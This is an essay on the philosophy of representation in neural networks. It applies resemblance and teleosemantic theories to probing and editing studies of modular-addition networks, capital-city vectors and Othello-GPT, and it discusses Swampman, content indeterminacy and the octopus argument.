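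The control condition guards against a similar mistake. An edit aimed at grammatical number might also scramble the network's information about which words go together. The network would then get the verb wrong, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it had been relying on number.

No experiment can fully meet these conditions, because nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore treats the evidence as a matter of degree. Researchers can train many probes, prefer the smallest edit that works, and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. Sometimes two properties may be so entangled that no edit changes one without the other. Harding suggests that there may then be no fact about which one the pattern represents.

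The fruit experiment comes fairly close to this procedure. Its cycle of probing and erasing resembles iterative null space projection, a technique in which Harding identifies two weaknesses. It erases only what linear probes can find, so a later layer might still decode the property non-linearly. It also erases more than the *ablate* condition requires, making the probe's predictions completely uncertain and removing information about any other property whose directions overlap with the erased ones.

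An alternative is to swap in the activation vector from another sentence that differs only in the property, such as "The men with the children ___ at us". The network really produces this vector. The swap is informative only if the network got the number right in the second sentence. For many properties, it is also hard to find two inputs that differ in nothing else.

Harding's procedure tests whether a network uses information, which it could do without using any relation among its states. To test a structural correspondence, the researcher has to edit the relation itself. The fruit experiment does this, but moving every fruit to the same point destroys the fruits' individual positions as well as the distances between them. Rotating the whole layout by 90 degrees could separate the two. The rotation would preserve every distance and would apply to the solved examples in the prompt too, so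 a network that relied on the relations should answer about as well as before. Shuffling the fruits among the same sixteen positions would break the relations and should impair its answers much more.

### A network that adds on a circle

The clearest case of an exploited correspondence comes from modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after they reach a limit, as the hours do on a clock. With twelve numbers, 7 + 8 = 3.

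Adding angles on a circle is one way to compute 7 + 8 modulo 12. If the numbers 0 to 11 sit 30 degrees apart, starting with 0 at 0 degrees, then 7 lies at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. These angles add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 3 lies at 90 degrees. Shifting the 8 forward by 30 degrees changes the answer to 4. Shifting both numbers forward by 30 degrees changes it to 5, even though the distance between them stays the same. The method therefore relies on each number's angle from zero, not just on the distances between numbers.

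Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a small one-layer network had learned this method on its own for 113 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon memorised its training sums but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right.

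The network works with coordinates instead of angles. It places the number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is the number of times that the full set of numbers winds round the circle. It then combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

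Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct answer.

One circle would not be precise enough. With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side score 0.998. The network instead uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

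Nanda and colleagues read this method off the network's weights and then tested it. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula lowered the loss on unseen sums. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

This is very good evidence of causal sensitivity. The network multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, so we can follow the computation that uses their positions instead of inferring it from the effects of an edit. The computation also explains why success depends on the match, since the same multiplications would give wrong answers if the numbers were in the wrong places on the circles. We can predict which wrong answers. Moving a number one place along on all five circles should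 put the answer off by exactly one. This is more specific than predicting that performance will get worse, which would be true of damage to almost any important part of the network. Moving the number on only one circle should have a less clear-cut effect, because the five circles would then support different answers.

A network can correspond perfectly to a structure that is irrelevant to its task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explains that multiplication modulo 113 has the same circular structure as addition if zero is excluded. But the numbers must go around the circle in a different order, such as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, where each number is three times the previous one, modulo 113. A network that kept the numbers in counting order and added their angles would correspond perfectly to the sequence of whole numbers but multiply incorrectly.

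Finding a circle doesn't show how a network uses it, either. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the method above as the "clock" algorithm and mentions an alternative called "pizza". The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the twelve-number circle, 7 and 8 add up to 3, as do 0 and 3, so the midpoints of the two pairs lie on the same line through the centre, the first in the direction of 225 degrees and the second in the direction of 45. A probe could find the same circle in both kinds of network. A single network can also run both algorithms in parallel.

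The circular solution also appears in another type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that received the numbers as pictures. But all of these networks learned one small, perfectly regular task, and the evidence from models trained on ordinary language is much less clear-cut.

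### One vector for every capital

If the difference between the vectors for France and Paris is the same as the difference between those for Poland and Warsaw, a network could find any country's capital by adding one fixed vector to the country's vector. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for such a fixed vector in language models.

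In one experiment, researchers gave a model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they converted the activation vector into a prediction, using the same operation that the model applies after its last layer. In GPT2-Medium, the top prediction after layer 18 was "Poland". Layer 19's feedforward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, then added a vector to the activations, and the top prediction became "Warsaw".

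Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and tried it on other countries. Their new prompts were nonsense, such as "table mug free China" over and over, so that nothing in them called for a capital. They replaced the output of the model's last six feedforward networks with the saved vector, and "Beijing" rose to the top. They repeated the experiment with two other tasks, putting words into capital letters and putting verbs into the past tense:

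| Task | Correct answer came top | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the vector made the correct answer more likely without making it the top answer. On average, the correct capital rose from roughly tenth place to third. Some results were wrong, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that the model only weakly associated less frequently mentioned countries with their capitals.

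A vector from a single prompt about Poland could hardly help with so many other countries unless each country's capital lay in roughly the same direction from it. The vector probably didn't just trigger a lookup of the capital in later layers either, because the edit replaced all the remaining feedforward networks, where models seem to store most of their facts. So the result is decent evidence that the model's processing is sensitive to this relation, at least for some countries.

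Williams extends the result "somewhat speculatively". He imagines that the model computes the offset from the France vector to the Paris vector in the prompt, then applies the same offset to the Poland vector. This would clearly use a relation between vectors. But the example in the prompt might only cause the model to add a "capital of" vector learned in training, without comparing France with Paris. Williams leaves the mechanism to future research.

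The experiment provides less evidence about success relevance, because the researchers did not vary how well the countries and capitals lined up. One could measure how close each country's vector comes to its capital's after the addition, and check whether the model answers ordinary questions better when the two are closer. But even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because if the training data rarely mentions a country, that could cause both a misplaced vector and worse answers. A better test would be to move some of the vectors in or out of line and see whether the answers get better or worse.

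The same model can also use a correspondence in one task and not in another. When the answer already appeared in the prompt, removing many of these feedforward networks did comparatively little harm, because the model could copy the answer. Merullo and colleagues also did not find the mechanism in relations that aren't one-to-one.

### Squares and lines in Othello

The edits to Othello-GPT show that changing the state of a square on the network's internal board changes the predicted moves to suit the altered board. The edits also support success relevance, because the new predictions are often wrong for the game actually in progress. The network's success in a real game therefore depends on its internal board matching the real one.

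Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that the network's grasp of the board is "integrated and relational", and that the network treats the facts about the squares as a system. The edits give this some support. Legal moves depend on whole lines of discs, so the edits could hardly work so well unless the later layers responded to combinations of squares.

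But a system can respond to combinations of vehicles without using a relation among them. Suppose a row of light switches is wired to a lamp that comes on whenever three neighbouring switches are on. If we moved the switches to different rooms with the wires still attached, the lamp would behave as before. The wiring reflects which switches were neighbours in the row, but their positions have no effect on the lamp. A walker using a paper map, by contrast, relies on the distance between two marks.

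Othello-GPT could be like the switches. Its weights might connect the right squares to each other even though no relation among the directions that encode those squares matches the layout of the board. Editing individual squares can't show whether such a relation exists, because the network would respond the same way in either case.

An experiment could test whether the network uses similarities between directions. Suppose that squares on the same line have similar directions. A researcher could alter the directions to remove this similarity, while making sure that each probe could still read its own square, and compare the effect on the network's predictions with that of random alterations of the same size. If the predictions got no worse than they did under the random alterations, that would suggest the network does not use the similarity, like the colour of the neurons in Shea's example.

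The existing evidence leans towards separate wiring rather than direct use of the board's layout. Beckmann and Queloz report a preliminary analysis by Lin and colleagues from 2024, which suggests that the network relies on many separate local rules. One applies only if a player has just moved on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Lines in Othello work the same way everywhere on the board, so a network that used the layout directly could treat them all alike. Having a separate rule for each location is more like having a separate set of wires. The same analysis found features that track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common late in a game, such as those on the edge. These features presumably help the network without carrying any information about individual discs.

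For a resemblance theorist, then, the Othello edits are strong evidence that the network uses 64 separate indicators in combination, but weak evidence that it uses a relation among those indicators to stand in for the geometry of the board. This distinction matters less to anyone who thinks use alone is enough for representation.

### When an edit misleads

All of these experiments assume that an edited network still works as it normally does. Harding mentions the risk that an edit will push an activation vector so far from its usual values that the later layers behave strangely. The more layers follow the edit, the more these effects can build up. The output may then get worse for reasons unrelated to the property the researcher meant to change.

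Random edits of the same size are a useful but incomplete check, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. An edit of a given size may therefore be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. An edit is more convincing evidence if it produces a specific new answer that the researcher predicted, as the Othello edits did.

Even a specific result can mislead if the edit activates a *dormant pathway*, a problem that Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in 2023. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers. The first is 1 when a disc is black and −1 when it is white, but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 for every input the network receives. The network therefore makes no use of the disc's colour.

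Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally. A probe on the diagonal reads the colour perfectly, because the sum of the two numbers is 1 for black and −1 for white. To turn a black disc white, the researcher replaces only the vector's component along the diagonal with the one from a white example. This changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second number is no longer 0, so the output changes, possibly in the way the researcher expected. The pattern has passed both a probe test and an intervention test, although the network never used it.

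Researchers can detect this problem by checking the edited vector for values that the network never produces. In the example, both numbers have such values. Researchers can also edit the parts of a direction separately. In the example, changing the first number alone would have no effect. The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, since the search may pick out a dormant pathway. The risk is lower for the Othello probes, because researchers trained them only to read the board.

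Edits can also fail to change the output even though the network uses the property. In Li and colleagues' Othello experiments, a later layer sometimes restored an edited disc to its true colour. A network may have several mechanisms that produce the same answer, which Beckmann and Queloz consider the norm in large language models. When one Claude model adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that its last digit is 5. Disabling the third might not change the answer, because the second already supplies the last digit.

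In studies from 2025, language models judged whether arguments were logically valid. The models contained a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms, which responded to how plausible the statements were, could override it. If a researcher disabled the circuit in such a case, the answer might stay the same even though the circuit had been working properly.

An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the correspondence. Harding suggests following the network's prediction from layer to layer, as Merullo and colleagues did, instead of looking only at the final output. An effect that appears after one layer and vanishes after another suggests that later layers repaired the change. Repeating the edit at several layers, as Li and colleagues did, makes repair harder, but each further edit may move the network further from any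 state it would reach on its own.

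## Identifying the consumer and the function that training gives

Researchers can tell that an edit made a network's answers worse only if they have a standard for good answers. Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. Williams wants a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's choice, and like most use-based theorists he looks for it in the system's history. Roughly, a system succeeds when it brings about the kind of outcome that explains why it came to work as it does. To apply this to a network, we have to find the part that uses a state and then work out which of the state's effects explains why training kept it.

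### The bee dance

Ruth Millikan published her theory in 1984 and often illustrates it with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb, waggling as she runs in a straight line. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the sun and the food, and she waggles for longer when the food is farther away. Other bees follow the dance and fly out to the food.

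Millikan's account of what the dance represents has four steps:

1. **Find the producer.** This is the mechanism in the dancing bee that turns her trip into a dance.
2. **Find the consumer.** This is the mechanism in the other bees that turns the dance into a flight. Natural selection shaped the two mechanisms together, because colonies got more food when the flights fitted the dances.
3. **Find the mapping rule.** If a second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre, a dance that lasts *t* seconds at an angle *a* to the vertical maps to the place *t* kilometres away at an angle *a* to the sun.
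4. **Find the condition for success.** The content is whatever had to be the case, according to the rule, for the consumer to do its job in the historically normal way. The job here is getting bees to food. A two-second dance 40 degrees to the right of vertical therefore has the content that there is nectar two kilometres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

The "historically normal" way of succeeding is the one that explains why natural selection kept the arrangement, whether or not it is the usual one. A bee blown off course into a field of clover has found food, but accidents like that don't explain why bees follow dances. The dance is about nectar rather than air because the place where there has to be nectar changes with the dance, while bees need air to fly in whatever the dance.

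Millikan's theory allows for error. If an experimenter takes away a dish of sugar water while a bee is dancing about it, the dance is false, even though the bee has done nothing wrong. The theory also doesn't require representations to be reliable. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, and a signal for a rare danger can be useful even if it is usually a false alarm. So on this theory, a probe that finds only a weak correlation doesn't rule out representation.

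The mapping rule is itself a structural correspondence. If the bee turns her dance by ten degrees, the corresponding place moves ten degrees around the hive. Millikan needs the rule because bees can dance about places no bee has danced about before, and the past successes of other dances give a new dance its content only if some rule connects them. Use-based and resemblance theories therefore overlap. Newman objected that there are far too many ways to match one set of things with another, and Millikan answers him by using the consumer's history to select one of them.

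Millikan's requirement is much weaker than the one for a map. It concerns the range of possible signals, and that can be very small. A bell that is either ringing or silent has a mapping rule with two entries. The 64 separate indicators in Othello-GPT could therefore meet her requirement even if no relation among them matches the geometry of the board.

### Producers and tasks

Other philosophers agree that function determines content but look for the function elsewhere. Karen Neander's main example, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, is a state in a toad's visual system that fires when something small, dark and moving appears. Toads with this state caught more flies, so natural selection kept it. Neander holds that the state represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond to them. Millikan holds that it represents food, because the toad's feeding mechanisms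 needed food to succeed. In a network, Neander's approach means studying what the earlier layers respond to, and Millikan's means studying what the later layers need.

Nicholas Shea starts from the whole system. A **task function** is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning across a range of circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. Williams lists the three processes that Shea accepts:

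- natural selection, as when frogs that catch food leave more offspring;
- contribution to the system's own persistence, as when a frog survives because it catches food; and
- learning from feedback, as when a reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to it.

Frogs snap at little black flying things, and this habit stabilised because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious. The task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has failed at it. The frog's internal states get their content from the correlations or correspondences that explain how it succeeds at the task.

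Shea's approach has two advantages for studying networks. It doesn't require a single part to be the consumer, and it accepts learning, as well as natural selection, as a source of function. But applying it still requires knowing the mechanism, because many correlations could be involved in a success without explaining it. Landau and Keren therefore consider it essential to study how a network's components interact.

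### Three candidates for the consumer

Suppose a state in a middle layer of Othello-GPT labels E6 as "mine". One candidate for its consumer is the set of later layers, which take the state as input. A player can place a disc on C6 if D6 belongs to the opponent and E6 to the player. If later layers raise the probability of C6 when the states for D6 and E6 label them "theirs" and "mine", they succeed when both labels are correct. The state therefore represents who owns E6, because the later layers' success depends on it.

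If the consumer is instead the output layer, the content concerns the next move. This layer turns the final vector into a score for each of the 60 squares, so the vector only has to indicate which squares should score highly. The content might be descriptive, such as "C6 is legal", or directive, such as "make C6 probable". Millikan thinks that simple signals are often both, and calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations. The bee dance, for instance, both indicates where the nectar is and sends bees there.

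Some of the disagreement about whether language models represent anything but words seems to come from the choice of consumer. The later layers are better candidates than the output layer for the consumer of a middle-layer state, because they are the layers that operate on it. If the output layer were the only consumer, every state in the network would be about the next token, more or less by definition. By the same reasoning, the tongue muscles would be the only consumer in a toad, and its visual system would be about tongue movements.

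A third candidate for the consumer is the person reading the output. People act on a model's words, for instance by buying a ticket to Warsaw, but they never receive its activations, so they can be consumers only of the text. Grindrod (2024) uses this distinction in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He doubts that language models have contentful states of their own, but argues, partly from Millikan's theory of language, that their words can still be meaningful.

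Millikan holds that people keep copying a word because using it benefits both speakers and hearers, and that this gives the word a function that doesn't depend on what any one speaker has in mind. A language model's words descend from billions of earlier uses, unlike a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand, which isn't copied from anyone. If Grindrod is right, a model could write meaningful sentences about Warsaw without any internal state that represents Warsaw, so meaningful text isn't evidence of a world model.

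### Does gradient descent give functions?

According to the dominant theory of biological function, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the relevant history can also occur within an individual's lifetime, through learning that works like selection.

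Networks learn by **gradient descent**. After each batch of examples, a program calculates how the loss *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics. The crucial difference they see is that mutations are random, while changes to the weights always go towards lower loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

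Natural selection favors some variants over others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, so no variants die out. This difference is harder to dismiss, and it is a problem for versions of the theory, such as Justin Garson's, that require a population in which some members last longer or multiply faster than others.

A small example shows what gradient descent does instead. Suppose a state *s* is always 1 or −1, the correct output *y* is also 1 or −1, and the network's output is *ws*. If the loss is the average of (*y* − *ws*)², it works out as

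*L* = 1 − 2*w*·E[*sy*] + *w*²

where E[*sy*] is the average of *s* times *y*. The loss is lowest when *w* = E[*sy*], so that is where training takes the weight. If the state matches the correct output 90% of the time, *w* settles at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it matches only half the time, *w* settles at 0, and the state has no influence on the output. There were no rival variants, but the state still has its influence *because* it covaries with the correct output. That seems to be the part of the selection story that matters for function.

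Some training is more like a contest. Researchers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight fades unless it keeps lowering the loss. In the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the memorised sums and the circular method coexisted for a while. Weight decay then removed the memorised sums, while the circular method survived because it achieved the same results with smaller weights. Anyone who requires a population could treat the solutions inside one network as its members.

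Not everything in a trained network gets a function this way. A state that no later layer uses has no effect on the loss, so training can't have kept it because of what it tracks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg are willing to call such a state a world model if it matches the world perfectly, but a teleosemantic theory would deny that it represents anything.

Another problem is that Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights but hypothesize that *activations* represent the world. Weights last through training, while an activation vector exists for only one run. Most games of Othello have never been played before, so the vectors they produce have no past successes. Bee dances suggest a solution. A dance about a new field has no history either, but the mechanism that produces dances does, and the new dance derives its function from that mechanism through the mapping rule.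 Similarly, a network's weights could have the function of producing vectors that match positions according to a rule, and a new vector would get its content from that rule.

### What training favours in Othello

The synthetic Othello games are a good test case because it is clear what would lower the loss. A program chose each move at random from the legal ones, so the past moves matter only through the position they led to:

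*P*(next move | all moves so far) = *P*(next move | board, player to move)

If two games reach the same position by different routes, with the same side to move, the best prediction is the same for both. Opening style, strategy and skill make no difference, because the games were generated without players.

Suppose that 30 squares are empty and 8 of them are legal moves. A network that spreads its prediction evenly over the empty squares gives each a probability of 1/30, for a loss of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. It could do somewhat better by using the positions of the discs, because a legal move must be next to an occupied square, but the positions alone usually don't determine which moves would trap a disc. A network that also tracks who owns each disc can give each legal move a probability of 1/8, for a loss of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it gets just a few discs wrong and includes two illegal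 moves as a result, its loss rises to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Training therefore favours any state that tracks ownership, as long as later layers can use it.

This gives a teleosemantic argument that the state for E6 represents who owns E6. Later layers came to rely on the state because doing so lowered the loss, and it lowered the loss because the state matched the disc. If the state reads "mine" when the disc is the opponent's, it fails to perform the function that training gave it. The edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues support the claim that later layers rely on the state. The explanation of why they came to rely on it depends on the reasoning about the loss, which can't be tested by probing or editing the finished network.

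The argument is limited because the loss depends only on which moves are legal. Training therefore favours tracking the discs only as a way to predict legal moves. A network can also predict them in other ways, and late in the game Othello-GPT often seems to find the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. The disc states can still have the function of tracking the discs, since Millikan requires only that this tracking helped often enough to explain why training kept the states. But some of the network's local rules may have narrower functions, such as detecting one pattern that makes one move legal.

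In the tournament games, the players chose their moves for strategic reasons, so a state might have lowered the loss by tracking which squares good players prefer. A disc's owner is relevant to that as well, but we can't assume that legality alone explains why training kept a state.

Researchers could test the teleosemantic explanation by training another copy of the network on games in which a player may place a disc on *any* empty square, with trapped discs changing colour as usual. The list of moves would still determine who owns each disc, but ownership would no longer help to predict the next move. If the explanation is right, probes for ownership should do little better on this copy than on an untrained network. If they did just as well as on the original, ownership would look like a by-product of processing lists of moves, with no function of its own.

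### Predicting text

It is harder to say what training on ordinary text favours. The text carries information about the world, because people wrote much of it in response to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a language model with someone who has read about enriched uranium but never been near it. Her thoughts are still about uranium, because a chain of testimony connects them to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain.

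That shows at most that a model's states carry information about the world, not that they have the *function* of carrying it. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin, who doubts that predicting the next token could give the states this function. Training rewards a model for matching a text, whether or not the text is true.

Williams illustrates the problem with an imagined case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a short time hardly anyone hears about it. A model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to predict what people write, because people are still writing "Warsaw". Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't favor a true continuation over a false one that is equally common. Williams concludes that a model with no other training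 has the task of producing probable text.

A model trained only to predict tokens may do more than predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call the inference that it does nothing else the *redescription fallacy*, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The function of a part can differ from the criterion that shaped the whole. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, but the function of an eye is to see, which is how eyes contribute to having offspring. Similarly, Othello-GPT was trained only to predict tokens, but there is a good case that some of its states have the function of tracking discs.

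Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a language model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next token, from *ultimate* functions it may serve by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They think pretraining can sometimes select for states with content about the world, though only indirectly.

Williams also accepts this possibility and describes how it might work. Suppose a model has to predict which capital will be named in a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might retrieve the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth, using the facts to predict a falsehood. Or it might rely directly on which names people tend to write together, without any intermediate step that has the function of matching the real capitals. Othello has no such rival explanation, because its rules make the position the only basis for prediction. In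 ordinary text, what people write usually agrees with the facts, so a state that tracks either will lower the loss.

A country's capital isn't always the city most often mentioned with it. People may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common pairings more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. For a model that has only been pretrained, better performance has to mean predicting text better, not giving more true answers.

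Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They trained probes for latitude and longitude on two pretrained language models, then moved the activations for a city towards or away from the values that the probe associated with its true location. Moving them away made the models considerably worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, which he thinks is the wrong standard for these models, and that they didn't compare the match with geography to a match with word use. The study is good evidence that the models use the direction the probe found, but it doesn't show whether training kept that direction because it matches geography or because it matches word use.

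### Training on human preferences

Most chatbots go through further training after pretraining. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and then scores the language model's answers. Training adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, consider training on raters' judgments a better source of functions that involve the world. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsity is part of why the model becomes less likely to give it. This argument doesn't require the model to have cameras or robot arms. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model trained only on text could have states about the world, and that a model also trained on images might lack them if its training never selected for them.

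The argument depends on what the raters know. Suppose developers continue to train the model after Poland has quietly moved its capital:

| Source of feedback | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|
| Texts written by people who haven't heard the news | Warsaw |
| Raters who have heard the news | Kraków |
| Raters who haven't heard the news | Warsaw |

Feedback from raters who don't know the facts is no better evidence of world-involving functions than training on text. In an early version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein wrote that developers train models to predict text "and then to tell people what they want to hear". That description is fair if raters reward answers that sound right, but too harsh if they check the facts. The case that preference training gives models world-involving functions is therefore strongest on topics where raters could recognise false answers and did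 penalise them.

Grindrod rejects the attempt to find mental content in these models, partly because he thinks fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference. Pretraining does usually take far more time, money and computing power, but size alone doesn't seem decisive. A short period of selection can give an old structure a new function, as when feathers that had kept animals warm became useful for flight.

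A more serious difficulty is that the argument has to apply to particular states, because preference training doesn't by itself give a new function to each of a chatbot's states. Suppose pretraining has already produced a state that tracks capitals, and preference training leaves it unchanged. Perhaps training preserved the state because changing it would have led to false answers that raters disliked. Or perhaps no rater ever saw a question about capitals, and training never tested the state. Preference training helps explain why the state is still there only in the first case. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know which questions the raters saw and whether disrupting the state during training would have lowered the reward.

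### A network that nobody trained

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical duplicate of a person. "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but evolution didn't shape him and he has never learned anything. If content depends on history, none of his states represent anything, which many people find hard to believe.

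The same problem arises for networks. Suppose a faulty random-number generator happens to fill a file with the exact weights of Othello-GPT. This accidental network makes the same predictions as the trained one, probes read it equally well, and edits have the same effect. On Millikan's theory, only the trained network represents the board. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file is different from the accidental one because its weights come from the original's training, so it shares the original's history.

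Millikan accepts the verdict. She thinks history partly defines what counts as a representation, and she is not trying to capture everyone's intuitions about imaginary cases. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because it didn't come from the bank. The drawback of this reply is that content no longer explains anything about how a network works from one layer to the next, since the accidental network works the same way without having any content. A defender can say that content is instead meant to explain why the trained network is right so often, whereas the accidental network is right only by coincidence.

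According to Landau and Keren, Shea agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. This applies less readily to a network, because its weights usually stay fixed once training ends. If the accidental network never learns, it might still persist because people keep using it for its good predictions. That might count as stabilisation on Shea's theory, but then the network would come to represent the board without any change inside it.

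Millière and Buckner also mention that the intentions of designers might give some artificial systems their functions. Nobody designed the accidental network, but an engineer could find the file and install it as an Othello program. Its states would then have a function, but only because the engineer gave them one. That is a serious drawback for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to show that a model's states have meaning independently of how people interpret them.

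The remaining option is to leave history out and define function by what a state contributes now. Both networks would then represent the board, which is probably what most people who work with networks would expect. But this option needs a criterion for which present effects count as contributions. The accidental network predicts legal moves well and illegal ones badly, and nothing in its weights makes predicting legal moves its task. Resemblance theories have the same problem, because they too require that a match help the system succeed. They can avoid the Swampman problem only if there is a standard of success that doesn't come from history or from an observer.

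Real networks have histories, so the objection doesn't cast doubt on any particular claim about them. But on a historical theory, researchers need to know how a network was trained to establish what any of its states is for. Many developers release a model's weights without its training data or a full record of its training. Anyone who has only the weights can run every probe and edit described so far, but those tests can't establish a state's function on such a theory.

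## Deciding what the pattern is about and when it is wrong

Even a complete record of a network's training can leave several answers to what a state represents. The same problem arises for the brain state that makes a frog snap at small, dark flying things. Around the frog's pond, nearly all of these things are flies and nearly all of the flies are food, so the state covaries about equally well with small dark things, flies and food. The frog behaves the same way whichever of these the state represents, and the choice affects only which snaps count as mistakes. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the state is correct if it represents a small dark thing, but false if it represents a fly or food.

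Philosophers call this problem the **indeterminacy of content**. In a version that Millière and Buckner use, flies usually cause the frog's state, but bees sometimes do. If causes alone determined content, the state would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

The same thing can happen with a probe. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability research, borrows the philosophers' example of someone who mistakes a cow at night for a horse. Suppose a state in an image network responds to 97 photographs of horses and three of cows in the dark. A researcher could conclude that the network made three mistakes, or that the state represents "horse, or cow at night" and the network made none. More photographs won't show which conclusion is right, because the researcher already knows what the state responds to.

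### Boards or histories

The disc states in Othello-GPT pass the tests so far about as well as anything does, but they can also be interpreted in another way. Every position, together with whose turn it is, corresponds to the set of move lists that lead to it. A state could represent that the discs are in a certain position, or that the moves so far belong to the matching set. In a real game, one is true exactly when the other is, and the network has only ever received moves as input.

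There are still reasons to prefer the board. In the synthetic games, past moves affected the next move only through the position, and the move lists in a set share nothing but the position that would explain why the same moves follow them.

The edits to impossible boards provide another reason. No list of moves leads to any of these boards, so the set of matching lists is always empty. If the network's states represented sets of move lists, they would have the same content for every impossible board. But the network predicts different moves for different impossible boards, and its predictions are mostly right. Someone who prefers histories could reply that each square has its own content, such as "the moves so far leave E6 black", and that these contents can be combined even when no game satisfies them all. That reply is consistent, but it describes the moves only by their effect on the discs.

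So it seems better to read the pattern as being about the board, although for the synthetic games that board was only a record inside a computer program.

### The octopus

A pattern in a language model might be about text rather than the world. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that language models can learn only about text, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish *form*, which is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, from *meaning*, which they define as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form gets too little information to learn that relation.

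In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it has noticed that B often answers such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here. When they gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

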